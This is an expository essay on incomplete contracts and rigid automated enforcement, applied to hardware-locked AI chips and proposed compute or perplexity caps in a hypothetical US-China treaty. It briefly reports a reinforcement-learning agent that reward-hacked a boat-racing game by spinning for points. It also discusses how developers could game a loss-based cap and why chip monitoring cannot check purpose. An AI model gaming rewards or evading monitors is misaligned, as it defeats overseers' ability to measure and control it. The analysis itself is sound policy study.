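# Incomplete contracts and the rigidity of fully automated enforcement

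## What is an incomplete contract, and what does automatic enforcement change?

An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not specify what should happen in every situation that could arise. Economists use the word "contingency" for a possible future situation that affects what the parties should do, such as a strike at a supplier, a new law banning the product, or the arrival of a cheaper substitute. A complete contract would have a term for every contingency. Such contracts are found in economic models but not in practice. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) observed that real contracts are vague on some points and omit others, and that lawyers had long known this.

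The omissions usually do little harm, because people can repair the agreement later. The parties change the terms, or someone with authority decides what a vague term means in the case at hand. Machines now enforce some agreements without either kind of repair. A program on a blockchain can pay out money as soon as a coded condition is met, and researchers have proposed AI chips that would block any computation an international agreement forbids. Such machines apply the terms as written, including any mistakes.

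### Gaps, and who fills them

In Hart's example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for the quantity, quality and price of the mine's coal. The plant's owner wants pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the mine less to produce and the plant more to burn, and since the contract doesn't mention ash, the mine's owner may be entitled to deliver it.

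The two sides can renegotiate, which means agreeing to change the terms after they have made the contract. Here the plant's owner would offer to pay more for low-ash coal. The plant's owner would be in a weak bargaining position, because hauling coal from another mine is expensive. Economists call the mine owner's use of that dependence hold-up.

The other remedy is discretion, which gives somebody the authority to decide, case by case, whether and how a term applies. A judge has some discretion, and so does the mine's owner, who may choose what sort of coal to dig when the contract doesn't specify it. Hart and Sanford Grossman called the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle a residual control right, and they argued that owning an asset amounts to holding that right. By buying the mine, the plant's owner gains the right to order low-ash coal. The drawback is that the mine's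 manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a better way of running the mine and may stop looking for one.

The theory's main idea, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) summarizes it, is that a contract can specify who decides even when it cannot specify what to do. Hart points to a study of start-up financing by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that contracts often give the investor voting or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The parties can write such a contract without foreseeing why the company might do badly, as long as they agree on a number both can check and on who will then make the decisions.

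Economists had been asking since Ronald Coase's work of 1937 why some business happens inside firms and some through contracts, and Oliver Williamson began to write about the problem at length in the 1970s. The literature was still informal in the summer of 1983, when Grossman and Hart spent ten days on why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. By Hart's account, they were thinking about it the wrong way until they dropped the assumption that the contract was complete. They published their model in 1986, and Hart and John Moore developed it further in 1990. Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Bengt Holmström, who had worked on how to pay people whose effort an employer can measure only roughly. Williamson looked mostly at the damage done when bargaining goes badly after an event the contract didn't cover. Grossman, Hart and Moore assume that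 this bargaining goes smoothly, and they find the damage earlier, in investments that people never make because they expect to be in a weak bargaining position.

Bargaining goes smoothly only if both sides can see what the contract left out. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable only if someone can also prove it to whoever enforces the agreement. A client and a consultant may both know that the consultant's report was slapdash, yet neither may be able to prove it in court. Whether a fact is verifiable depends on the enforcer, so replacing a judge with a chip changes which facts an agreement can use. A judge can hear witnesses and read old letters, while a chip can register the operations that pass through it and very little else, though it can count those more exactly than any witness.

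Even judges often lack the information they would need to fill the gaps in a contract. The legal scholar Robert Scott argues in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that parties want promises firm enough to justify investment but flexible enough to adapt, and that legal enforcement alone rarely provides both. Many parties write a simple contract and plan to renegotiate once they know more, relying in the meantime on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity to keep each other honest.

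### Detecting, judging and carrying out

Enforcing a contract means detecting a breach, judging it, and carrying out the consequence. In fully automated enforcement, machines do all three without any human decision.

The economist Joshua Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, gives a simple model from which one can read off why anybody would want that. Alice has promised Bob something that costs her *c* to perform. Bob can pay *m* to check whether she did. If he challenges her, she can pay *z* to produce hard evidence, and if she has none she pays him a penalty *d*. Bob does not need to check every time. He needs to check with a probability *p* high enough that cheating does not pay, which means *c* < *p*(*d* − *z*), so his expected bill for checking comes to at least *mc*/(*d* − *z*). Bob has made a promise in return, and Alice has to check on him in the same way. The penalty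 has to exceed the cost of evidence, and the agreement is feasible only if the total value it creates for the two of them is greater than

(*c*_A + *c*_B) × (1 + *m*/(*d* − *z*)),

where *c*_A and *c*_B are Alice's and Bob's costs of performing. If a check costs 1 and the penalty exceeds the cost of evidence by 10, the need to check adds a tenth to the cost of every promise. Machines that make checking or proof cheaper shrink that surcharge, and some agreements that were not worth signing become worth signing. The model takes for granted that Alice and Bob know what they want from each other. It has no variable for the discovery that they promised the wrong thing.

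Familiar arrangements leave very different amounts of this work to people:

| | Detecting a breach | Judging it | Carrying out the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | People | People | People |
| Escrow account | People | People | Prepared in advance |
| Vending machine | Machine, for the buyer's payment | Machine | Machine |
| Smart contract | Machine, for facts on the blockchain | Machine | Machine |
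| Locked AI chip | Machine, for computations on the chip | Machine | Machine |

In an escrow arrangement, the buyer pays a third party before the seller delivers. Someone still has to inspect the goods and decide whether they are acceptable, but no one has to collect money from an unwilling buyer, because the third party already holds it.

The phrase "smart contract" goes back to the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), who defined it in *Smart Contracts* as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo called the vending machine its primitive ancestor. The machine takes the coins, compares the sum with the price and releases the drink, and its lockbox only has to be strong enough that breaking in costs more than the coins inside are worth. The machine enforces only the buyer's half of the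 bargain. If a can jams, an ordinary machine does not detect that the seller has failed to perform, so the buyer has to find a human.

Szabo's more ambitious example was a car bought on credit. A digital lock admits only the owner, but if the owner misses payments, the software gives control of the keys to the bank. Another protocol has to remove the bank's claim once the owner has paid off the loan. Szabo wrote that it would be "rude" to disable the car while it is doing 75 on the freeway, and that the protocol would need exceptions for hardship and for situations like that one. Somebody has to think of those exceptions before the loan begins, whereas a repo man who sees children in the back seat can decide on the spot to come back the next day.

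Programmers now use the term more narrowly, for code that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, as a later overview also titled *Smart contracts* explains. The program takes in a transaction, applies a fixed algorithm to it, and either changes its own records or sends out a new transaction. If the program holds the money, nobody has to collect it. The weak step is detecting whether a condition has been met. Gans imagines a payment that falls due if it rains in a particular place next Thursday. Code can express that condition, but it needs a data source for the rain, and if the source wrongly reports rain, the program still makes the payment.

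Szabo pointed out that protocols, unlike most real-world contracts, must be unambiguous and complete. A program is complete in that it does something (possibly nothing) for every input, including inputs its programmers never imagined, but the agreement behind it can still be incomplete. When the agreement doesn't cover a case, people must fill the gap in a paper contract, whereas code follows a default that perhaps nobody chose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments between AI agents, describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but has no clause requiring their dates and destinations to match, so every booking can pass the check even if the trip is useless.

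The locked AI chip takes automatic enforcement furthest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and everything going in or out of the chip passes through it. The second processor counts the computation behind each intermediate result and attaches the count to that result as a verifiable receipt, so that many chips working together can add up what a whole training run has used. If the next operation would take the run past a limit, the second processor blocks it. Szabo would class this as proactive enforcement, which makes breach impossible, as opposed to reactive enforcement, which deters breach or recovers the damage.

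Rival states have no third party that they all trust to verify and enforce their agreements, and the chip is meant to take that party's place, according to an earlier report by the same group, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They also worry that a single violation could do so much damage, or confer so much power, that nobody could punish it.

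The chip still cannot enforce every rule. Petrie and colleagues concede that a search for weaknesses in a computer system can be the same computation whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them, so the chip cannot enforce a rule that bans only the second purpose. It also enforces nothing outside its own enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) supplements the chips with factory oversight, a registry of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies that look for secret stockpiles, with retaliation against anyone they catch. People still do the detecting, judging and punishing for that part of the agreement, while the rules on the chip run without them.

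### Two states and a cap

Governments are still far from signing anything like this. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, the agreement is very incomplete. An officer who approves every strike is involved, but arguably an officer who only switched the system on that morning is too. Two governments that keep talking can live with this vagueness, which may even have helped them agree, but a chip could not apply such a term.

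Suppose two rival states go further and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Every advanced chip in both countries carries the same ruleset, a set of machine-readable rules that determine which computations the chip may run. The ruleset blocks any training run that would exceed the cap. Both governments are approvers, so changing the ruleset requires a cryptographic signature from each. Inside the data centres that use these chips, neither government has to rely on the other's word or decide how to punish a violation.

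Some years later a third state, which never signed, overtakes them both. The two governments can see this through their intelligence services and published results, but the chips have no input for it. Should the cap lift, and on whose evidence? Relative position matters a great deal to the likely signatories. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and it is hard to believe that either state would do nothing while an outsider took first place.

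The cap may also stop matching the danger. Better training methods might let a model well below the limit do what once took far more computing, so that the cap blocks harmless work and allows dangerous work. Petrie and colleagues admitted in 2024 that it is difficult to predict what rules a developing technology will need, so they made the rules programmable. But in this example both states must sign an update. If the outdated cap favours one of them, that state has good reason to refuse or to ask for something in exchange.

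A rule can also be faulty. Suppose an update meant to catch disguised training runs misclassifies the systems hospitals use to read scans, and blocks them in both countries overnight. Neither government wanted this, and they may agree within an hour that it was a mistake. Who can switch the rule off before the paperwork is done, and what prevents a government from using that power when there is no emergency?

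Making the terms harder for anyone to change or halt lets each state rely more safely on the other's promise, but it also keeps both states bound when the terms turn out to be wrong.

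## Why can an agreement about AI not foresee every contingency?

The two governments might try to avoid these problems by writing a better cap. They could bring more engineers into the negotiations, take another year, and add terms covering outsiders, better training methods and faulty updates. How much that would help depends on why the terms were missing.

Sometimes an agreement omits a situation because nobody imagined it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game and rewarded for scoring points. It learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. In other cases the parties imagine a situation, but working out a term for it would take more effort than the term is worth. They may also leave out a term they want because it depends on a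 fact nobody can prove to the enforcer.

More negotiating time helps with situations nobody has imagined, and cheaper lawyers help with terms that cost too much to write, but neither helps when a term depends on a fact that can't be verified. For example, it is easy to imagine a third state overtaking the two signatories, and a negotiator could write "the cap lifts if an outsider takes the lead" in under a minute, but the chips have no way to detect that this has happened.

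People also leave gaps on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that some parties plan to renegotiate, while others would rather leave a question to a judge with better information. They add that a party may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal a secret. If a company can train good models with much less computing power than its rivals think, it has little reason to propose a clause about training efficiency.

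### When another term stops being worth writing

The economist Henry Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, models the cost of writing contract terms using the example of Quincy, who wants to buy a used van from Genevieve. Each clause they add spares them a possible dispute. They deal with the most likely and most expensive problems first, so each further clause saves less than the one before. It also costs more to write, because the remaining problems are more complicated. They stop when the next clause would cost as much as it saves, which leaves the contract incomplete.

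As a rule of thumb, a clause is worth adding if

*p* × *D* > *k*,

where *p* is the probability of the contingency, *D* is what a dispute would cost without the clause, and *k* is the cost of writing it. Say there is a 1% chance of some unusual gearbox trouble, and a dispute over it would cost $10,000. The clause is worth $100. If the lawyer charges $150 to draft it, Quincy and Genevieve do without.

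AI makes drafting cheaper, but Thompson points out that it also makes lawyers cheaper in court, so its net effect on the completeness of contracts is ambiguous. If the cost of drafting the clause falls to $75 and nothing else changes, the parties include it. If the dispute would also now cost only $5,000, the clause is worth $50, less than it costs to draft, and they leave it out. Thompson expects the effect to differ by trade. Contracts should become more complete for large infrastructure projects, where almost any delay is expensive, and less complete for commodities, where a court can resolve the occasional dispute. People who trade with each other repeatedly gain less from extra clauses, since they can often settle things informally.

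Fully automated enforcement changes this calculation because it involves no court whose costs AI could reduce. *D* becomes the damage done while a machine applies a term that doesn't fit, plus whatever the other side charges for agreeing to a correction. Cheaper drafting then pushes only towards more terms, so an agreement enforced by a locked chip would probably be much longer than an ordinary treaty. Its length is still limited, because every coded term can contain a mistake or clash with another. The parties also have to agree on what should happen in each case. An AI system can quickly produce a thousand scenarios, but two rival governments would have to bargain over who gives way in each of them.

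Thompson also doubts, in a footnote, that generative AI will greatly reduce the cost of verifying what has happened or of enforcing a right, because its strength is producing text. Thompson wrote this in 2024, and it may underrate what AI systems can now do with evidence. Still, however well an agreement is drafted, a chip cannot act on information it does not receive.

### Agreeing on payoffs instead of events

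The parties may not need to describe future events. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that being unable to do so need not matter if the parties can foresee the possible payoffs, with their probabilities, and can commit not to renegotiate. The contract refers only to what things will be worth. The parties fill in the physical description later, when they know it, and the contract gives them reasons to do so honestly.

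A small example, based on a type of scheme that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988, shows how that could work. A seller will make something for a buyer next year. Neither can yet say what it will look like, but both know it will be worth either 10 or 14 to the buyer. They want the price to equal that value, so that the seller gets the full reward for making it well. Next year both will see what it is worth, but no court will be able to tell.

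The buyer and seller agree that the buyer will announce the item's value and pay that amount. If the buyer announces 10, the seller may challenge. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 5 and then gets an offer to buy at 12. If the buyer accepts, the item was evidently worth more than 10, and the seller receives the 12 and the fine. If the buyer declines, there is no sale, the seller also pays a fine of 5, and a charity keeps both fines.

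Suppose the true value is 14 but the buyer says 10, and the seller challenges. The buyer, having already lost the fine of 5, accepts the offer at 12 and ends up with 14 − 12 − 5 = −3, whereas honesty would have left the buyer at 0. Now suppose the true value is 10, the buyer says so, and the seller still challenges. The buyer declines to pay 12, and the seller loses 5 instead of earning 10. So the buyer tells the truth and the seller has no reason to challenge. The court only has to check announcements and payments.

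The scheme fails if the buyer and seller can renegotiate, because it depends on a wasteful punishment that both would later want to cancel. After a declined offer, the seller still has an item worth 14 to the buyer and, we assume, nothing to anyone else, so they strike a new deal at 7. A buyer who lied can now decline the offer at 12, pay 7, and finish with 14 − 7 − 5 = 2. The seller finishes with 7 − 5 = 2, less than the 10 from letting the lie pass. The seller therefore doesn't challenge, and the buyer gains by lying.

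Hart and Moore based their reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), on this weakness. Two parties who both want to replace a contract can generally do so, and courts will enforce the new one. Ilya Segal reached a similar result in *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999). In these models the good could take many forms, and nobody knows beforehand which one will turn out to be the right one to trade. If the contract lets the buyer choose, the buyer can demand an extremely expensive version, and if it lets the seller choose, the seller can deliver a worthless one. Either would do so only to have something to give up in the renegotiation. As the number of possible forms grows, the best available contract becomes hardly better than none.

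Maskin and Tirole reasonably replied that, in the theory of hold-up, people invest too little because they foresee a weak bargaining position. If they can foresee that, they can foresee payoffs, and it is odd to assume that they are too short-sighted to put those payoffs in a contract. Maskin and Tirole also gave conditions, including risk aversion, under which their result survives renegotiation. Neither side clearly won the dispute, but it established that "nobody can describe the future" is not a sufficient explanation for incomplete contracts.

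In an agreement about AI, locked hardware could supply some of the commitment that Hart and Moore thought was missing. If nobody holds a key that can change the ruleset, the two governments cannot renegotiate what the chips do, although they can still make side deals about everything else.

The assumption that fails for AI is that the parties can foresee the possible payoffs. The buyer and seller knew that the answer would be 10 or 14. Rival states would need a similar list of what future AI systems might be worth to each of them, with probabilities attached, and the people who build the systems don't have one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next stage of training to bring transformative capabilities, but wrote that "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

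The scheme also requires both sides to see the payoff when it arrives, and a state that has gained a military advantage will usually hide it. This problem remains even if a government needs only coarse payoffs, such as "we lead" and "we fall behind", and can put rough odds on those. The fines would have to outweigh the gain from lying about such an advantage, and it is hard to think of a fine that large that a state would pay.

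### How a compute cap drifts

A cap on training compute only partly avoids the need to predict how AI will develop. The parties can set one without knowing what future models will do, and chips can count operations very well. But the cap uses the number of operations as a proxy for the model's capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a training run at the agreement's cap of *C* operations can achieve after *t* years what would have taken *C* × *r*^*t* operations at signing. With a threefold fall each year, a run at a cap of 10^26 operations can achieve after two years what once took 9 × 10^26. Threefold now looks low. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from many capability tests with data on how much compute developers used, and estimates the fall at about sixfold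 a year. At that rate, a run at the same cap can achieve after two years what once took 3.6 × 10^27 operations, and the parties would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24 to hold capability constant.

(This is a rate for training. The price of running a finished model has also been falling, but that price depends on chip costs, competition and much else, and it is the wrong number to use for a training cap.)

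The parties could write the drift into the ruleset by having the cap tighten on a schedule, but they would then have to agree on the rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose a little under twofold a year. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the cap in the example, and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so the figure doesn't refute Epoch AI's. But after two years, caps based on the two figures would differ by a factor of about ten.

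AI progress may not be steady either. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that since February 2026 the measure had been improving about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, there may be no lasting acceleration. Under either explanation, a schedule fixed in 2025 would have missed the jump.

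The clearest evidence of drift came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had long assumed much larger numbers. A treaty that capped training at 10^26 operations that week would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the disclosure applied to most of the models, not all of them, and the strongest ones may well have used more.

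Lawmakers use the figure of 10^26. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but has urged a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. At Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on training methods, which would shorten that time.

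A cap can't be lowered indefinitely as smaller runs become dangerous, because smaller runs need fewer chips, and small groups of chips are easier to hide. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people will get hold of small amounts of unregistered computing power, and think this tolerable because the most powerful models need so much more. backslashN concludes from Anthropic's figures that unmonitored computing power may soon be enough for dangerous work, if it isn't already. Aarne and Petrie call the technical thresholds for deciding which chips should carry locks "always imperfect", and want governments to monitor and renegotiate them.

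### OpenAI's proposal to cap perplexity

If compute is a poor proxy for capability, the parties could try to limit something closer to capability itself. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on those limits. They also want companies to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. As a measure, they pointed to perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

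Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. One then looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as for a coin toss. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they measure it before any later training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from the single process of learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities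 at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test data, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a contract term. If somebody finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the operations, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity cap would still bind. Pachocki's proposal also resembles the start-up contracts that transfer control when earnings drop below a set level. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and on a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour that they must reach before exceeding it. They would not have to predict what a model beyond the limit could do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.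 That criticism is harsh but not absurd, since the number and the milestone have yet to be agreed.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, then gave three reasons why loss makes a poor limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Faisal gives the numbers. Three OpenAI models have almost the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, while a fourth has a lower loss than any of them and only a middling score:

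| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap set between 0.876 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The index comes from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but the loss figures are OpenAI's own, and other readers interpreted them the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A perplexity cap just below GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between.

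Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reply, says that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Developers have for years used loss as an honest research tool because they wanted it low and had no reason to fool themselves. A cap gives them a reason to want it high. A company might, for instance, keep text resembling the test data out of pretraining and teach the model that material afterwards. David Manheim, who posted the Davidmanheim piece, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

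The remaining objection is that companies that honestly kept to the cap would put their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely source of models that stray from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure their models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any shared limit. OpenAI staff correctly replied that one can adjust for this, but somebody has to choose the adjustment, and the choice favours one company or another.

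Kaplan would rather track what a model can do after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are much harder to check with a chip, since people have to design the tests, keep them secret, and decide whether a model was really trying.

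### What a chip cannot check

Some facts cannot be captured by any measure the parties choose, such as the purpose of a search for weaknesses in a computer system. If a defender and an attacker use the same model on the same code and get the same list of flaws, every number that passes through the chip is identical. Any rule the chip applies depends only on those numbers, so it must either allow both searches or block both. A faster processor or a better ruleset would not help, because the two act differently only later, when the defender patches the flaws and the attacker demands money from the victim.

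Adding more chips doesn't help either. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for rivals who don't trust each other's hardware, in which each bloc builds its own security processor to the same specification and the device locks if their outputs differ. This protects against a processor with a hidden back door. But on a question of purpose, two processors without back doors have the same information and will always give the same answer.

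The parties can try to replace the purpose with something verifiable. For example, the ruleset could require a cryptographic signature from the owner of any software the model is about to search. This works tolerably for a bank's private code but badly for the open-source programs that banks, hospitals and armies all run, because anyone may download and examine them, and strangers do much useful security research that way. The agreement therefore either blocks these researchers or also admits attackers. Intelligence agencies may know which laboratory is preparing an attack. That makes the fact observable, in the economists' sense, but the chip cannot use it unless the agreement lets someone enter it, and enforcement then depends on whom the parties trust to do so.

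### The terms that law and custom supply

Most ordinary contracts work even though they are full of gaps of all these kinds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law and shared custom, which supply the missing terms. In their example, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise states no exceptions, but neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They don't need to write this down because both know roughly what a judge or a neighbour would say.

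A program contains only the terms that somebody put in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts to reward functions, the formulas that tell an AI system in training how good each outcome is. They call errors in these formulas "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. The boat-racing system was given the equivalent of a contract's text without the common understanding that a race is for finishing. A ruleset on a chip would also lack that kind of understanding. An official told to stop disguised training runs would know not to shut down hospital scanners, even without a clause about hospitals. They want researchers to build AI that can supply implied terms as people do, which raises the question of who controls the AI that interprets the rules.

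It is less certain how much a treaty would lose without implied terms. Two rival states have much less in common than the pea farmer and the buyer, who share a legal system, a language and probably many acquaintances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires governments to interpret their agreements in good faith and in light of their purpose, but there is often no court that can make them do it, and each government tends to interpret the purpose in its own favor. Governments that expect this of each other might accept a chip that applies the terms quite literally in exchange for not having to argue about what the other side left unsaid.

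## What is lost when enforcement cannot bend?

Two governments that distrust each other might not much miss unwritten terms, but businesses rely on them every day. So when smart contracts appeared, lawyers asked what firms would lose by switching to code. Jeremy Sklaroff, then at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the best-known answer in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017). He argues that code takes away deliberately vague wording and the freedom to let a breach go, both of which are useful to firms.

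### Vague words and forgiven breaches

A company hiring a sales agent could list everything the agent must do, but the list would take far too long to write and still miss something. It could demand sales, but no agent can guarantee them. Most contracts instead require "commercially reasonable efforts" without defining the phrase. If the two sides later disagree about what it means, a judge decides, knowing what the market was like and what the agent did. The parties avoid the cost of defining the term and accept a small chance of paying for a trial. Over the years, judges' decisions also give the phrase a fairly stable meaning, which parties to later contracts can use for free.

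A smart contract can't use such a phrase. Many computers run the same program and must reach the same result, but they have no common way to work out what is reasonable. In principle, the parties could upload the customs of their trade and the history of their dealings. But they pay the network for every operation, and Sklaroff expected the fees to be prohibitive.

When enforcement cannot bend, the parties lose the freedom to waive a term after signing. Suppose a supplier sends a good customer a poor batch and makes up for it by letting her pay sixty days late. The contract has no such option, but they can agree to the delay over the phone. Under a smart contract, the money leaves her account on the due date. To postpone the payment, the two would have to write a new contract, and once they start bargaining, one of them will ask what happens after the next poor batch. They could have coded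 a power to defer payment at the outset, but they would have had to think of it and agree on its limits in advance, which an informal arrangement lets them avoid.

Businesses had tried to automate their contracts before. From the 1970s, thousands of firms linked their computers through electronic data interchange, a standard format for orders and invoices. Enthusiasts expected it to replace paper contracts, but it never did. Commentators later found no reported lawsuit over a contract made this way, which could have either of two explanations. Precise data could have left nothing to argue about, or, as Sklaroff thinks more likely, managers could easily change the arrangements and settled problems among themselves.

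Vatiero argues in *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts* that inflexibility adds to the total cost of a smart contract. Parties who can't adapt later must either write far more terms at the start or accept bad results, which weakens the usual argument that smart contracts are cheap because nobody needs a court. In one of Vatiero's examples, a smart contract locks a rental car if the customer hasn't paid. The car's owner has an accident and needs to get to hospital. The customer is willing to drive, but has too little money in the digital wallet to start the car. Both want to depart from the contract, but they can't do so in time. Under a paper contract, they could drive to the hospital and settle any dispute about payment later.

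Courts can also adapt a contract when the parties disagree. The aluminium producer Alcoa had a long-term contract with the Essex Group that tied the price to an index of industrial prices. After the oil shock of 1973–74, Alcoa's electricity costs rose much faster than the index. Alcoa sued, and the court changed the price, holding that both sides had meant the clause to track Alcoa's costs. Vatiero thinks the court did its job well. American judges have seldom followed the decision, and Essex could fairly say that it had bargained for the index. But courts can be useful without rewriting many contracts, because firms that know a judge might step in have a reason to reach a sensible compromise first.

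### Where rigid terms are worth having

Both critics accept that rigid enforcement has its uses. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post (2018) summarizing the argument, Sklaroff allows that smart contracts suit the simplest transactions, in which the parties can define performance fully or will never need to change it. Firms would keep the difficult terms in an ordinary master agreement and let code handle the routine payments. Vatiero adds that smart contracts may be cheaper in countries where courts work badly, even after counting the cost of the extra drafting.

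The comparison also depends on what people would have had without the contract. Two strangers in different countries who trade $200 of goods are never going to sue each other, so using a smart contract doesn't deprive them of a judge. In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, Raskin (2017) argues against the technology's more radical supporters that smart contracts can reduce the cost of doing business without replacing the state or its courts.

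Flexibility can also hurt the weaker side. A large retailer can ask a small supplier for another sixty days to pay, and the supplier may not dare to refuse. If payment is automatic, the retailer has less to gain by asking. The economists Richard Holden and Anup Malani argue that locking a contract's terms can also encourage investment.

Firm commitments may be most needed when programs deal with other programs. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that regulation is too slow to coordinate AI agents that meet only once or a few times, and that reputation does little among agents that can easily take on new identities. They propose binding agents with cryptography and smart contracts, but acknowledge that a perfectly binding commitment can still be carried out on the basis of false information, and that whoever relays the messages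 may profit from seeing them first.

So much depends on how often the terms turn out to need changing.

### How often ordinary contracts need repair

Road building gives unusually good evidence because public agencies record both what they ordered and what they paid for. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway paving in California. The state's transport department, Caltrans, lists the items a job will need and estimates the quantity of each, such as 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. Contractors bid a unit price for each item. Caltrans multiplies the prices by its estimates, and the lowest total normally wins.

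The estimates are never exactly right. When the difference is small, Caltrans pays the unit price for the amount the contractor used. When an item is off by a quarter or more, the two sides can renegotiate. They may also agree on unplanned digging if the ground under the road turns out to be unstable. Caltrans can deduct money for late or poor work, and contractors often dispute the deductions.

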